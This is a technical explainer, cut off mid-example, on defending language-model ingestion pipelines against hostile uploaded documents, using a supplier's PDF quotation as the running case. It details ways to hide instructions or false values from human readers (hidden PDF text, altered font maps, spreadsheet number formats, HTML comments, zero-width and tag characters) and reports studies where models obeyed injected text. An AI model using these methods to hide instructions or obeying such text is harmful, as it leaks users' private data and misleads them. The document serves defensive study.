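# Defending language-model pipelines against untrusted documents: sanitisation, outbound filtering and fail-secure upload settings

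## How an uploaded document reaches a language model, and where it can do harm

An ingestion pipeline is software that converts a document into text or images and passes these to a language model, a program that writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The model answers a user's question about the document, and a web page usually displays the answer. Firms use such pipelines to summarise contracts, screen job applications and compare bids. Many of the documents come from outsiders, who can put instructions for the model or scripts for the browser into a file. Either can cause private data to leave the system.

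A buyer might upload a supplier's quotation as a PDF and ask a purchasing assistant to compare it with the other bids. To answer, the assistant can also read the buyer's private files, including the budget and the rival quotations. The supplier wrote the PDF and would profit from seeing those files, or just from a favourable recommendation.

### From upload to answer

The application first accepts the file and stores it. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) divides such a system into 11 modules and draws the outer trust boundary here. The module that receives documents handles files that an attacker may have written. The modules directly behind it have no direct contact with outsiders, but an attacker can still reach them through whatever it lets in. Because the file stays in storage, it can affect answers long after the upload.

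An extractor then converts the file into text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes software that handles formats such as PDF, Word, HTML and program code, and keeps details such as the page number and section title so that the answer can cite them. The extracted text may include passages that a person looking at the page never sees. The next step is cleaning, in which sanitisation removes or neutralises parts of the document according to fixed rules, and normalisation rewrites the text into a standard Unicode form and removes invisible characters.

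A short quotation may fit whole into the model's input. For larger collections, developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application finds the passages most relevant to a question and gives the model only those. The software prepares the documents once, in advance. It cuts each one into chunks that fit the embedding model's limit, typically 512 tokens. The embedding model turns each chunk $c_i$ into a vector $\mathbf{e}_i = f_\phi(c_i)$, a list of numbers that lets the software compare passages by meaning. A database stores the vectors beside the original text.

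The remaining steps run each time a user asks a question. In the pipeline that *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) formalises, a retriever scores all $N$ documents in the collection against the question. A second scorer, the reranker, reorders the best $n$, and the model receives the best $k$ of those. Text that an attacker adds to one document must therefore pass two cut-offs to reach the model. A test that gives the altered text directly to the model skips both cut-offs, and so overstates the danger to a large collection. The cut-offs give little protection against the supplier's quotation, though, because the buyer is asking about that file and its passages will rank high. Chunking does not reliably break up an attack either. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes automatically generated trigger phrases that can persist through chunking and filtering.

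The application then builds the prompt by joining the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's question and the chosen passages into one text. If the assistant has tools, such as a search over the buyer's files, the model may request a search before it answers, and the application adds the results to the prompt. The model then writes its answer, often in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The application converts the Markdown to HTML, and the buyer's browser displays it.

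*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts attacks on this process into four groups: poisoning the stored documents, manipulating access during retrieval, exploiting the assembled context, and extracting protected knowledge. A hostile price quotation could involve three of the four. It enters as a poisoned document, takes effect once it is in the model's context, and succeeds if rivals' prices leak out of the system.

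### Why the model has no firm boundary and the browser has one

Prompt injection exploits the step where a developer joins trusted instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treats the response as if the two had been kept separate. In *indirect* prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in third-party content so that a model reading it follows them instead of the user's request. A well-known example is a job applicant's CV containing hidden instructions for a screening system to approve the candidate.

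That illustration comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into, say, a web form. Developers can stop it with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. A sentence from the system prompt and a sentence from page three of the quotation both arrive as tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. If it follows the first and merely summarises the second, that is a tendency it acquired in training.

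Developers can strengthen the tendency by training models to prioritise trusted instructions or by marking which text is data. David C objects that such methods try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully prevented. The post compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. This argument is based on how models work, and it leaves open how small the remaining risk can become. NIST also starts from the premise that generative models combine the data and instruction channels.

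WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, part of the HTML Standard that browsers implement, defines how to parse every document, well-formed or not. The first stage is a state machine that reads the characters in order. In the ordinary "data" state, it treats most characters as plain text, but a less-than sign switches it to the "tag open" state. A tag begins if the next character is a letter, whereas a digit makes the machine treat the less-than sign as text and return to the data state.

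The same rules let developers prevent this. In the data state, an ampersand starts a character reference, a code that the browser outputs as the text character it stands for. If a developer writes each less-than sign in the quotation as a character reference, none of them can open a tag there. Other rules apply inside a script element or an attribute, and developers do get them wrong, but they can work out and check the right treatment for each place in a page. There is no comparable way to rewrite an English sentence that reads like an instruction so that it keeps its meaning and the model is guaranteed not to act on it.

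### One document, two readers

In a cross-site scripting (XSS) attack, a browser runs untrusted content as script within a site the user trusts. According to MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, every such attack depends on a website accepting input that an attacker could have crafted and including it in a page without making sure that it cannot run. The script can do anything the site's own code can, such as read the loaded pages or send requests with the user's credentials.

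An upload feature meets the first condition by design, and an answer page that inserts model output as unescaped HTML meets the second. Suppose the quotation's product description contains script markup, which the extractor treats as ordinary text. The assistant correctly quotes the description, the page inserts the answer as HTML, and the script runs in the buyer's session.

The two attacks can also combine. An attacker can write a plain-English instruction for the model to compose the markup itself, so that the uploaded file contains no markup for an HTML sanitiser to remove. A file can also carry script that has no effect on the model and takes effect only when the browser displays it. A check designed to protect either the model or the browser therefore gives little assurance about the other. Even without script, a link or an image address in the answer can carry private data to the attacker's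 server.

### What the attacker controls

In this threat model, the attacker controls the file's visible text, hidden parts, metadata and structure. The attacker does not control the user's request, the model or the system prompt, and has no account on the system. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on systems that combine models with tools, calls this attacker the malicious content provider and gives a poisoned PDF as one example. The survey treats insiders, tampered software packages and compromised outside services as separate adversaries, and document checks are not designed for them.

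The user is therefore usually the victim, unlike in jailbreaking, where users try to get a model to ignore its own restrictions. NIST groups the possible harms under availability, integrity and privacy. For the purchasing assistant, these would mean that it stops giving useful answers, recommends the wrong supplier, or leaks the rival bids. The leak is the most serious harm here, and it depends as much on the assistant's access to private files as on the hostile text. If the assistant could read only the quotation and send nothing out, the hostile text could still distort a summary, but the assistant would have no rival prices to leak.

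Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but it is sound for deciding what an assistant may access, even where tests find that the model rarely follows such instructions.

Four kinds of defence apply along the route:

- Sanitisation removes or neutralises risky parts of the document before the model processes it, and of the answer before the browser displays it.
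- Detection uses a rule set, a classifier or another language model to judge whether text contains an injected instruction.
- Egress filtering controls what leaves the system, including links, images, network requests and secrets in answers.
- A failure policy settles what happens when a check errors, times out or is missing: a fail-open system lets the content through, and a fail-secure system blocks or holds it.

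Vendors combine several of these defences. Google describes a layered strategy for its Gemini products, and names emails, documents and calendar invites among the possible sources of attack. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### From a 2023 demonstration to injections on the open web

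The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first people assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions are in outside text that an application retrieves. They argued that processing such text resembles running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built around GPT-4. In one case, a user opened a web page beside the Bing Chat sidebar, and invisible instructions on the page affected the model.

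That paper already covers much of the later discussion. Greshake and colleagues described attackers who plant text for a system to retrieve, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it. They also foresaw instructions inside images, encoded instructions, and short injections that fetch longer ones. A hostile quotation resembles their case of a model that retrieves poisoned personal or documentation files. Their evidence consisted of worked examples on systems from early 2023, which showed that the attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed.

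In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report 12,075 confirmed prompt injections on public web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches by grouping and manual inspection. The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or roughly eight pages per million of the 1.2 billion addresses searched. More than half of the 27,860 candidates were false alarms, such as tutorials that discuss prompt injection.

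Site operators themselves had placed about 80% of the confirmed injections. To study what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added more from two services that scan internet-facing machines, for a total of 15,387. Of these, 8,894 tried to disrupt automated readers, mostly by making them produce garbage. Privacy or copyright restrictions were asserted in 4,093, while 3,096 tried to expose bots and only 13 tried to extract data. The most similar to the supplier's quotation were 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputations, 48 of which promoted a job candidate.

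These figures are a lower bound for explicit text injections on the public web. A keyword search misses unusual wording, most other languages and anything inside an image, and the archive has little content from behind logins. The archive also consists of web pages, while quotations arrive by email or through an upload form, so the count does not directly estimate how many uploaded files are hostile. A supplier who knows that an assistant will compare bids has a more specific motive for hiding instructions in a document than most website owners have for hiding them in a page.

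In April 2026, Google reported similar findings from its own scans of Common Crawl. It found pranks, search-engine promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, a small number of crude attempts at data theft, and some commands meant to delete the files on a user's machine. The malicious category showed a 32% relative rise between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no absolute numbers for that category and describes the attempts as unsophisticated, so the rise is better evidence of growing interest than of a large threat.

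Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They took 100 of them, gave each page to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The attacks achieved their goal in 3.9% of cases when the models received plain text (8.0% for small models), but in only 1.1% when they received the page's HTML. Part of that drop is spurious, because a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, mainly from inputs too long for the model. The researchers attribute the rest to HTML's structure, which contains signs that a passage is hidden. Converting the page to plain text removes those signs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

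These tests used models without tools and static injections from real pages, so the rates do not apply to a tailored attack on an assistant with access to private files. The effect of format is still directly relevant to uploads, because extractors normally produce plain text, the format in which models obeyed injections most often. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human readers.

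## What text extraction shows the model that readers do not see

A buyer who opens the supplier's quotation sees the page that a PDF viewer draws. The purchasing assistant usually works from the extracted text, which the buyer does not ordinarily see. The two can differ, most familiarly when the file contains hidden sentences. A file with no hidden sentences or instructions can also display one price on the page and yield a different one when its text is extracted.

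### How PDF separates drawing from text

A PDF page consists of drawing commands that place characters at given coordinates. The file stores each character as a numeric code. To display one, the viewer looks up the code in a font and draws the shape, or glyph, that it finds there. An extractor has no use for shapes. It needs to know which letter or digit each code stands for, and Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, set out the order in which it looks:

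1. The font may include a ToUnicode table, which maps codes directly to Unicode, the standard numbering of characters.
2. Without that table, the extractor uses the font's encoding to find the glyph's name and infers the character from the name.
3. Without either, it treats the code itself as a Unicode number.

A label called ActualText can also declare replacement text for a whole passage, which helps screen readers. ISO 32000, the PDF standard, does not require any of this declared text to match what the viewer displays. Keeping the two separate is useful because it lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts.

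Invisible text also has legitimate uses. In *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) calls invisible content "omnipresent" and lists metadata, accessibility features and scanned documents with OCR (optical character recognition, which turns a picture of text into characters). The visible page of a scanned contract is a picture, often with invisible searchable text on top. A pipeline that deleted all invisible text would leave the model nothing to read in such a file.

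### Four ways the page and the text can differ

Liu and Ming searched systematically for mismatches. They took a machine-readable version of the PDF rules, used a language model to propose places where programs might disagree, and generated 532 groups of test files. In 72 groups, open-source PDF programs extracted different text from the same file. They merged cases with a common cause and kept those in which the page looked stable but the extracted text differed from it. This left 25 "extraction gaps" in four families. Fourteen had no direct counterpart in earlier work on attacking language models through PDFs.

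Three gaps are semantic overrides, in which the file declares text that differs from the glyphs it draws. A supplier could alter the ToUnicode table so that every 9 on the page extracts as a 4. The buyer would then see a price of 9,900 while the assistant received 4,400. ActualText can do the same to a single passage. A filter for hidden text would not catch either change, because all the glyphs are visible.

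A document can hide text from the reader in eleven ways. For example, the text may be white on a white page, almost zero in size, fully transparent, beyond the edge of the page, underneath an opaque shape or in a disabled layer. Many extractors decode the text commands without checking whether the viewer displays the text, so they return the hidden words along with the rest.

Text extraction can change the reading order. A PDF can list its text fragments in any order, because their coordinates decide where they appear on the page. An extractor that follows the file's order may read down the columns of a table when a person would read across the rows, and attach a price to the wrong item.

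The remaining eight involve font decoding. If a font lacks its ToUnicode table or certain other details, viewers usually still draw the right glyphs, but extractors guess at the text in different ways. One extractor may return the letters in the wrong order, while another returns Chinese characters or nothing.

### How many products pass on the altered text

Liu and Ming ran the 25 gaps through 16 PDF processing stacks, including desktop readers, open-source libraries and converters made for language models. All 16 were open to several of the gaps, and every gap affected at least one stack. Among the ten programs that both display and extract text, Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, with 9, and the PDFium library had the most, with 22. The six text pipelines had between 10 mismatches (LlamaParse) and 20 (pypdf).

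A gap between the extracted text and the visible page matters only if it changes the model's answer. In March 2026, researchers sent one-page documents to seven commercial services through their official programming interfaces and asked for a summary or a short factual answer. They counted a gap as exposed if the answer adopted the altered text in at least one of ten calls. The number of exposed gaps ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. The threshold is lenient, but the results hardly depend on it. Of the 169 combinations of gap, task and service in which the answer adopted the altered text at least once, 161 did so in at least eight calls. In 1,260 control runs with the same visible content and no gap, no answer contained the altered text.

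The software between the upload and the model explains most of the variation. Three Anthropic models of very different ability exposed the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 through OpenAI's own interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which seems to remove some tiny or off-page text. Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 through its API and 19 in the web chat. Models run on a user's own computer had the same problem, with 16 gaps exposed in the desktop application Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. An operator therefore learns little from tests of the same model in another product.

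On one-page files, Gemini's web chat exposed none of the 25 gaps, although the programming interface exposed 12. Liu and Ming then added harmless filler pages and kept the attack on the last page. The web chat still exposed none at 40 and 80 pages, but it exposed 21 at 120 pages. Users were not told that the handling had changed. The researchers could observe only the answers, from which they infer that the product uses page images for short files and text extraction for long ones, probably to save money.

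The services now have newer models, so the exact counts will have changed. An operator can still repeat the measurement, because the test files can also be used to identify which extractor a pipeline uses. A four-page file combining four of the gaps produced a different result on each of the 16 stacks.

### Office files: stored values and displayed values

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files have a similar separation. Each is a ZIP archive of linked XML files, some of which hold content while others determine how it looks. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet whose total cell stores 1,000,000. The cell uses an ordinary number format that displays figures in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. Microsoft's markitdown, a widely used converter, ignores the format and passes 1,000,000 to the model.

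Li tested ten common extractors by placing unique marker strings throughout sample files and searching the output for them. In 31 places where a file can hold text, which Li calls channels, the output of at least one extractor differed from what a person sees in the default view. In 19 of these, extractors returned text that the reader does not see, such as speaker notes, hidden rows and text beyond the edge of a slide. In the other 12, they dropped visible text. Several Word extractors skip headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes, so a condition in the footer of a quotation might never reach the assistant.

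Extractors also change the text they keep. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned a cell's stored number where Excel displays a different one. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned the text boxes on a test slide out of visual order. All six Word extractors joined adjacent fragments of a word, even though one fragment could be hidden from readers.

Li built five attacks from these behaviours and tested them in October 2026 on four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Antigravity) and four chat assistants (Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude). Each product received each attack ten times, for 400 trials in total. An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the attacker's version without noting a discrepancy.

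| What the attack uses | What a person sees | What extraction can give the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | A total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Hidden text | A report that mentions no security certificate | A claim that the firm holds one | 65% |
| Hidden part of a word | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |
| Skipped footer | A maximum pressure of 80 psi | No limit | 58% |
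| Order of text boxes | The contractor indemnifies the client | The client indemnifies the contractor | 50% |

The attacks misled the systems in 64% of trials overall, and in 75% for the chat assistants alone. At least one attack worked against every system. Li used only a few files per attack and repeated them, so the figures apply only to these attacks, not to hostile Office files in general.

Products from the same company differed widely. Claude's chat assistant failed in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%, while Gemini failed in every trial and Google's Antigravity in 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the archive and inspected its parts separately. In one attack, Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Claude Code failed all ten trials of that attack by giving the stored number, though it resisted most of the others. Codex and Copilot CLI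 relied on standard extraction and failed in more than 80% of trials.

### Why injection detectors have nothing to find

Neither these Office files nor Liu and Ming's test PDFs contain instructions to the model. A detector that looks for instructions will therefore find nothing in a total of 1,000,000 or a contract clause with its two parties swapped. Training a model to ignore commands in documents does not help either, because the model is doing what the user asked, but with the wrong text.

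Li confirmed this by removing everything except the text. Three models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4) received either markitdown's output or the output from a clean version of the same document, with the same neutral question. The test covered four of the attacks and left out text-box order, which depends on the extractor. With markitdown's output, every model gave the attacker's answer in all ten trials of each attack. With the clean version, every answer was correct. A stronger model cannot recover, by reasoning, a display format that the extractor discarded. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items and found that they matched, because extraction had left those figures unscaled too.

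Attackers can use the same gaps to hide instructions, and in that case a detector has something to look for. Extraction still makes the instructions harder to detect because, as with web pages, it removes the signs that they were hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) studied this loss with 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of which carried a hidden instruction. PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, received only the extracted text and caught 25% of the injected test files. A classifier that combined the text with details of the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4.0%).

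Missing structure does not explain the whole difference. Unlike PromptGuard, the combined classifier had trained on files from the same generator as the test set. Classifiers that used structure alone also did poorly, and the combined classifier did worse than chance at ranking files in which an acrostic hid the instruction. The result supports inspecting a PDF before discarding its structure, but all the PDFs were synthetic and one page long, so it does not establish how well such a classifier would do on real uploads.

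### Filters and scanners

The easiest defence is to drop invisible text during extraction. OpenDataLoader, an open-source PDF extractor for language-model pipelines, does this by default. In Liu and Ming's tests, its filters removed text of nearly zero size, text squashed to zero height and text in disabled layers. They missed the other eight ways of hiding text, including white text, transparent text and text beyond the page edge. OpenDataLoader also failed on an altered ToUnicode table and two reading-order cases, so it exposed 11 of the 25 gaps in total, fewer than most stacks in the study. Its filters follow fixed rules about visibility and never check whether the extracted text matches the page.

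Kimi, one of the seven commercial services, mostly ignored whole hidden paragraphs but accepted hidden characters attached to the end of a visible reference code. A filter that works on large blocks of text can therefore miss a small but important change to a price or an account number.

A static scanner looks for the PDF structures that can make extracted text differ from what readers see, without rendering the page or searching for particular words. Liu and Ming's scanner took under 0.3 seconds per file on a collection of academic papers, while rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds on the same machine. Each of its rules caught the test file they had designed it for. This confirms that the rules work, but it doesn't measure how often they would catch files that an attacker has adapted to avoid them.

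Among 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web, the scanner reported a high-confidence semantic override in 0.46% and high-confidence hidden text in 0.28%. Among 4,722 academic papers, it reported a font-decoding problem in 6.81%. The researchers inspected 30 of those font findings by hand, and all were harmless, mostly the product of common typesetting software. Blocking every file with a font finding would reject about one paper in 15, so the scanner is better suited to flagging files for closer review.

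Such structures are even more common in Office files. Li examined 2,229 real files and found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and footers in 56% of Word documents. In 7% of spreadsheets, a number format made a displayed value differ materially from the stored one. A scanner that flagged these features would flag a large share of normal business documents. A check has to compare the extracted content with what a person sees to distinguish an attack from an ordinary file.

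*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that finds hidden prompts by comparing a document's extracted text with its rendered pages. The tool first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble common injections. It then renders the region of the page where each passage should appear, runs OCR on the image, and reports any suspicious words that the OCR did not find. Because it checks the rendered image, it does not depend on how the attacker hid the text. It found the hidden prompt in all 26 synthetic files and in 113 real ones, and wrongly flagged 3 of 3,257 conference papers (0.092%).

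The tool's perfect score on real files is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray found most of those files by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's list. The tool took 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, which is slow for an interactive upload. It would also miss a hidden price unless the text resembled a prompt, because it compares only the passages that its first step selects.

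### Rebuilding the reader's view

Li's defence for Office files, Prism, gives the model corrected text. It relies on the fact that the Office standard determines most of what a reader sees. A program can therefore work out the displayed content from the file without opening Word or Excel. Prism's static interpreter does this in five steps:

1. It collects the text from every relevant part of the file, including headers, footers and footnotes.
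2. It removes what the default view hides, such as hidden rows or white text on a white page.
3. It applies the display rules, so that the stored 1,000,000 becomes 1,000.
4. It puts the pieces in the order that the standard defines.
5. It joins them into text for the model.

The standard does not fix everything, so the position of a floating text box or the order in which a person reads the boxes on a slide can depend on the program that displays the file. For these cases, Prism renders the document with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and a vision model transcribes each rendered image. If the transcriptions agree, Prism uses their order; otherwise, it flags the region as ambiguous.

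Prism recovered what the reader sees for all five attacks. Li also generated 28 further files that varied the wording, the numbers and the hiding place. The same three models gave 84 wrong answers out of 84 with markitdown's text and none with Prism's. But the variants used mechanisms that the interpreter already handles. Li also tried eight slides with a box shifted just far enough to mislead a rule that sorts boxes into rows by vertical position, and the rendering step recovered the right order on all of them. In a separate trial, text half a point high got past the static interpreter, and Li has not yet tested the rendering step on such text. The interpreter also does not yet cover chart text in spreadsheets or the main content of presentations.

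Speed depends on whether a file needs rendering. The static interpreter takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 for markitdown, while the rendering step takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and nearly all presentations need rendering. Prism could therefore replace the extractor for spreadsheets without slowing most of them down. An operator who cannot replace the extractor can use Prism to check its output. In that mode, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents (2.6%). Checking mode is weaker against reordering because it ignores rearrangements of whole lines to avoid flagging ordinary layouts.

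### Rendering every page

A more general defence is to render every page and give the model the image, or the text that OCR finds in it. Text the viewer never draws cannot reach the model this way, and a false ToUnicode table does not change the glyphs on the page. The results for Gemini's web chat on short files fit this explanation. Li found further support in Notion, a document application that lets users choose among models. Two of the models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered from extracted text, and each failed in all 50 of its trials. Grok 4.6 also used a vision model to examine the rendered document, and failed in none of its trials.

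The main drawback of rendering is cost. Li puts text extraction at roughly a hundredth of the cost of rendering a document and having a vision model read it, and the difference grows with every page. Services therefore have a reason to switch back to text extraction for long files, as Gemini's web chat appeared to do at 120 pages. An attacker who knows the limit can add blank or harmless pages until the file exceeds it. To keep the protection, the operator has to render every page regardless of length, or hold files that are too long to render.

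OCR can also detect text that a person would miss. Murray found that the Tesseract OCR program could read near-white text on a white background, and had to blur low-contrast regions to bring its results closer to human sight. A pipeline that renders pages without a similar correction could still pass faint text to the model.

Rendering a document as an image keeps any instructions that are visible on the page. For example, a supplier can put a sentence addressed to the assistant in the small print of a quotation, where the buyer is unlikely to read it, and the image will include it.

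### Turning untrusted text into images

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) presents Pictionary, a defence that uses images to make models less likely to follow such instructions. It takes text that the application already has, such as an uploaded text file or a tool result, and draws it in black letters on a white image. The system prompt and the user's question remain text. Pictionary does not go back to the original page, so it does not correct mismatches between the page and the extracted text. If an extractor has returned a false price or a hidden sentence, the image will show it.

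The idea rests on how developers train models. They teach them to follow instructions mostly with written examples, and use images mainly as things to describe. Zhang and colleagues gave six models two harmless but conflicting instructions, one as text and one in an image. The models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image, although they followed either instruction almost perfectly when it came alone.

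Pictionary greatly reduced the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the attack achieved its goal) for some models but hardly changed it for others. The hardest test pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven human experts who spent 144 hours on the task. A banking case counted as a successful attack if any attack in the pool worked. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate fell from 83.3% with text to 31.0% with images. For Claude Haiku 4.5, under a system prompt instructing it to act without asking for clarification, the rate fell from 97.6% to 9.5%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell only from 100% to 97.8%. An operator would therefore have to test the defence on the exact model in use.

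In two sets of longer tasks, Pictionary raised the cost of each run by 26% to 55%. It also introduced copying errors: Claude Haiku 4.5 exactly copied 92.7% of words containing digits, @ signs or web addresses from images, against 100% from text. In a quotation full of prices and part numbers, getting about one in fourteen of these words wrong could do more damage than most injections. Success rates barely changed on customer-service tasks, but fell by 9 and 10 percentage points for two of the three models on software repairs, where a single wrong character can spoil an edit.

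The protection may also weaken as developers train models to act on what they see on a screen. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models on harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Pictionary adds no protection if the upload is a scan or a screenshot, because the attacker's instruction is already in an image.

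## Cleaning markup and Unicode before the model reads it

Suppose the supplier sends the quotation as a web page or an HTML email instead of a PDF. Developers have mature tools for untrusted HTML, but most are designed to stop cross-site scripting. Cure53's *DOMPurify*, a widely used sanitiser, accepts only the HTML tags and attributes on an allowlist and strips out whatever could run as script. By default it permits CSS, as well as ARIA attributes, which describe parts of a page to screen readers. A copy of its code on a Trend Micro help site also permits `alt`, which holds an image's text description, and `hidden`, which tells the browser not to display an element.

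These choices make sense for a browser. A paragraph marked `hidden` cannot run anything, and blind users need the alt text. But the paragraph's words remain in the file, and a model that receives the sanitised HTML, or text extracted from it, will read them. Plain sentences addressed to the assistant also remain, so an application can run DOMPurify correctly on every upload and still pass an injected instruction to the model. The application also has to sanitise the model's answer before the browser displays it.

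A policy for model input should instead test whether a person looking at the page would see the text. Patitas' *LLM Safety* documents a Markdown library with such a policy, `llm_safe`, which removes embedded HTML, invisible characters, and links and images whose addresses use script or data schemes. The library then produces plain text with labels around code and images. The policy names are misleading, though. `web_safe` is another name for `llm_safe`. The `strict` policy removes the most, but it replaces each image with its alt text, so an instruction hidden there still reaches the model.

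Developers also need to check whether a rule deletes a hidden element's words along with its tags, or only the tags. CommonMark, the standard form of Markdown, treats inline tags and the words between them as separate items. A rule that deletes only the tags would leave a hidden sentence in the document as ordinary text.

### Carriers and the rules for them

A carrier is the part of a document that holds an injected instruction. Different carriers need different rules:

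| Carrier | Why a reader misses it | Cleaning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden span | The styling makes the text transparent, tiny, white on white or not displayed | Delete the element and its text |
| Off-screen CSS | The styling moves the text outside the visible page | Delete the element and its text |
| Comment or metadata | Browsers do not display it on the page | Delete it |
| Alt text | Browsers normally show the image instead | Delete it, or label it as an untrusted description |
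| ARIA label | Only screen readers use it | Delete it |
| Zero-width or tag character | It has no visible shape | Delete the character |
| Look-alike character | A Cyrillic letter can look the same as a Latin one | Replace it, using a table of look-alikes |
| Visible sentence | It may be in small print | Redact known phrases; other wording remains |

It takes several tests to decide whether a page displays a piece of text, because white text on a white background can have a normal size and off-screen text can have high contrast. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of websites that show AI agents different content, checked each piece of text on the rendered page for visibility, font size, clipping, placement and colour contrast. A program that reads only an element's own attributes can miss styling set in a stylesheet.

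Attackers hide injections differently on web pages and in code repositories. Among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, elements no more than one pixel wide or high appeared on 788 pages, CSS rules that switch off display or visibility on 270, and clipping on 104. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined the README files of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of 107 hidden passages addressed to AI systems, 105 were in HTML comments and only one used invisible Unicode. Comments are easy to write, and they attract little attention because they are common in legitimate files.

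A carrier works only if the model receives it and acts on it. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, placed harmless instructions in 140 test pages, using one of eight carriers for each page. They gave two models both the HTML source and the visible text, and asked for a summary. The injection succeeded on 41 pages with Llama 4 Scout (29%) and on 22 with Gemma 9B (16%). All the successes came from description tags in the page header, comments, fully transparent text and hidden scripts. Alt text and ARIA labels produced none, but each carrier had few trials because carriers were assigned to pages at random.

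### Repairing the characters

Zero-width characters take up no space on the page but change the tokens that the model receives. An attacker can put them inside a phrase so that a filter no longer recognises it. They can also make a model less accurate when the text contains no injected instruction. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses from a list of named options. Inserting a zero-width space after every character reduced one fine-tuned version's correct answers by 72%. Removing such characters therefore also protects the accuracy of ordinary answers.

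Normalisation usually applies a standard Unicode form called NFKC, which replaces variants such as full-width letters with the ordinary ones. NFKC leaves zero-width spaces in place, so the software has to delete them separately. It also leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a". *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, therefore first uses a table to replace look-alike characters. It then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, removes accents, deletes all Unicode format characters (the category that includes zero-width and directional marks) and collapses repeated spaces.

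Look-alike characters are harder to repair reliably than zero-width characters. *Attacking Only Half the Data*, a 2026 study of AI-text detectors, found that cleaning restored 97% of documents with inserted zero-width characters to their exact original bytes. For look-alikes, Unicode's full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for a shorter, hand-picked table. But the full list made four of the nine detectors misclassify more human writing as AI-generated, while the shorter table did not. An operator should therefore test a look-alike table on clean documents before adopting it.

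An attacker can write whole sentences in invisible characters called tags, which mirror the ordinary alphabet. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains why deleting them once may not be enough. Java stores each tag character as two halves. If an attacker places a complete tag character between the halves of another, deleting the inner one joins the outer halves into a new tag character. AWS's solution is to repeat the deletion until the text stops changing, and to delete unpaired halves too.

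Normalisation does not decode text. The scanner described in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) caught instructions disguised with look-alikes, zero-width characters and HTML character codes, but missed those in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline* suggests running a language-identification service on each document and examining any whose language it cannot confidently identify. A quotation made up mostly of part numbers might also fail that check. Normalisation can even help an attacker by restoring a garbled instruction, as a later replication found.

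### Four steps, applied to the quotation

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) presents an open-source defence for systems that screen CVs. Its four-stage cleaning algorithm would suit a quotation equally well.

This example is an HTML quotation for 40 pumps at £825 each, with harmless test material added. A white, zero-size sentence contains a request for the assistant to mention tulips, and an HTML comment contains the same request. The part number contains a Cyrillic letter. A line of small print repeats the request in well-known injection wording, with zero-width characters between the letters. Another visible line contains a polite request in wording that no filter lists. The last line is a fake version of the marker that the application uses to close a block of untrusted data.

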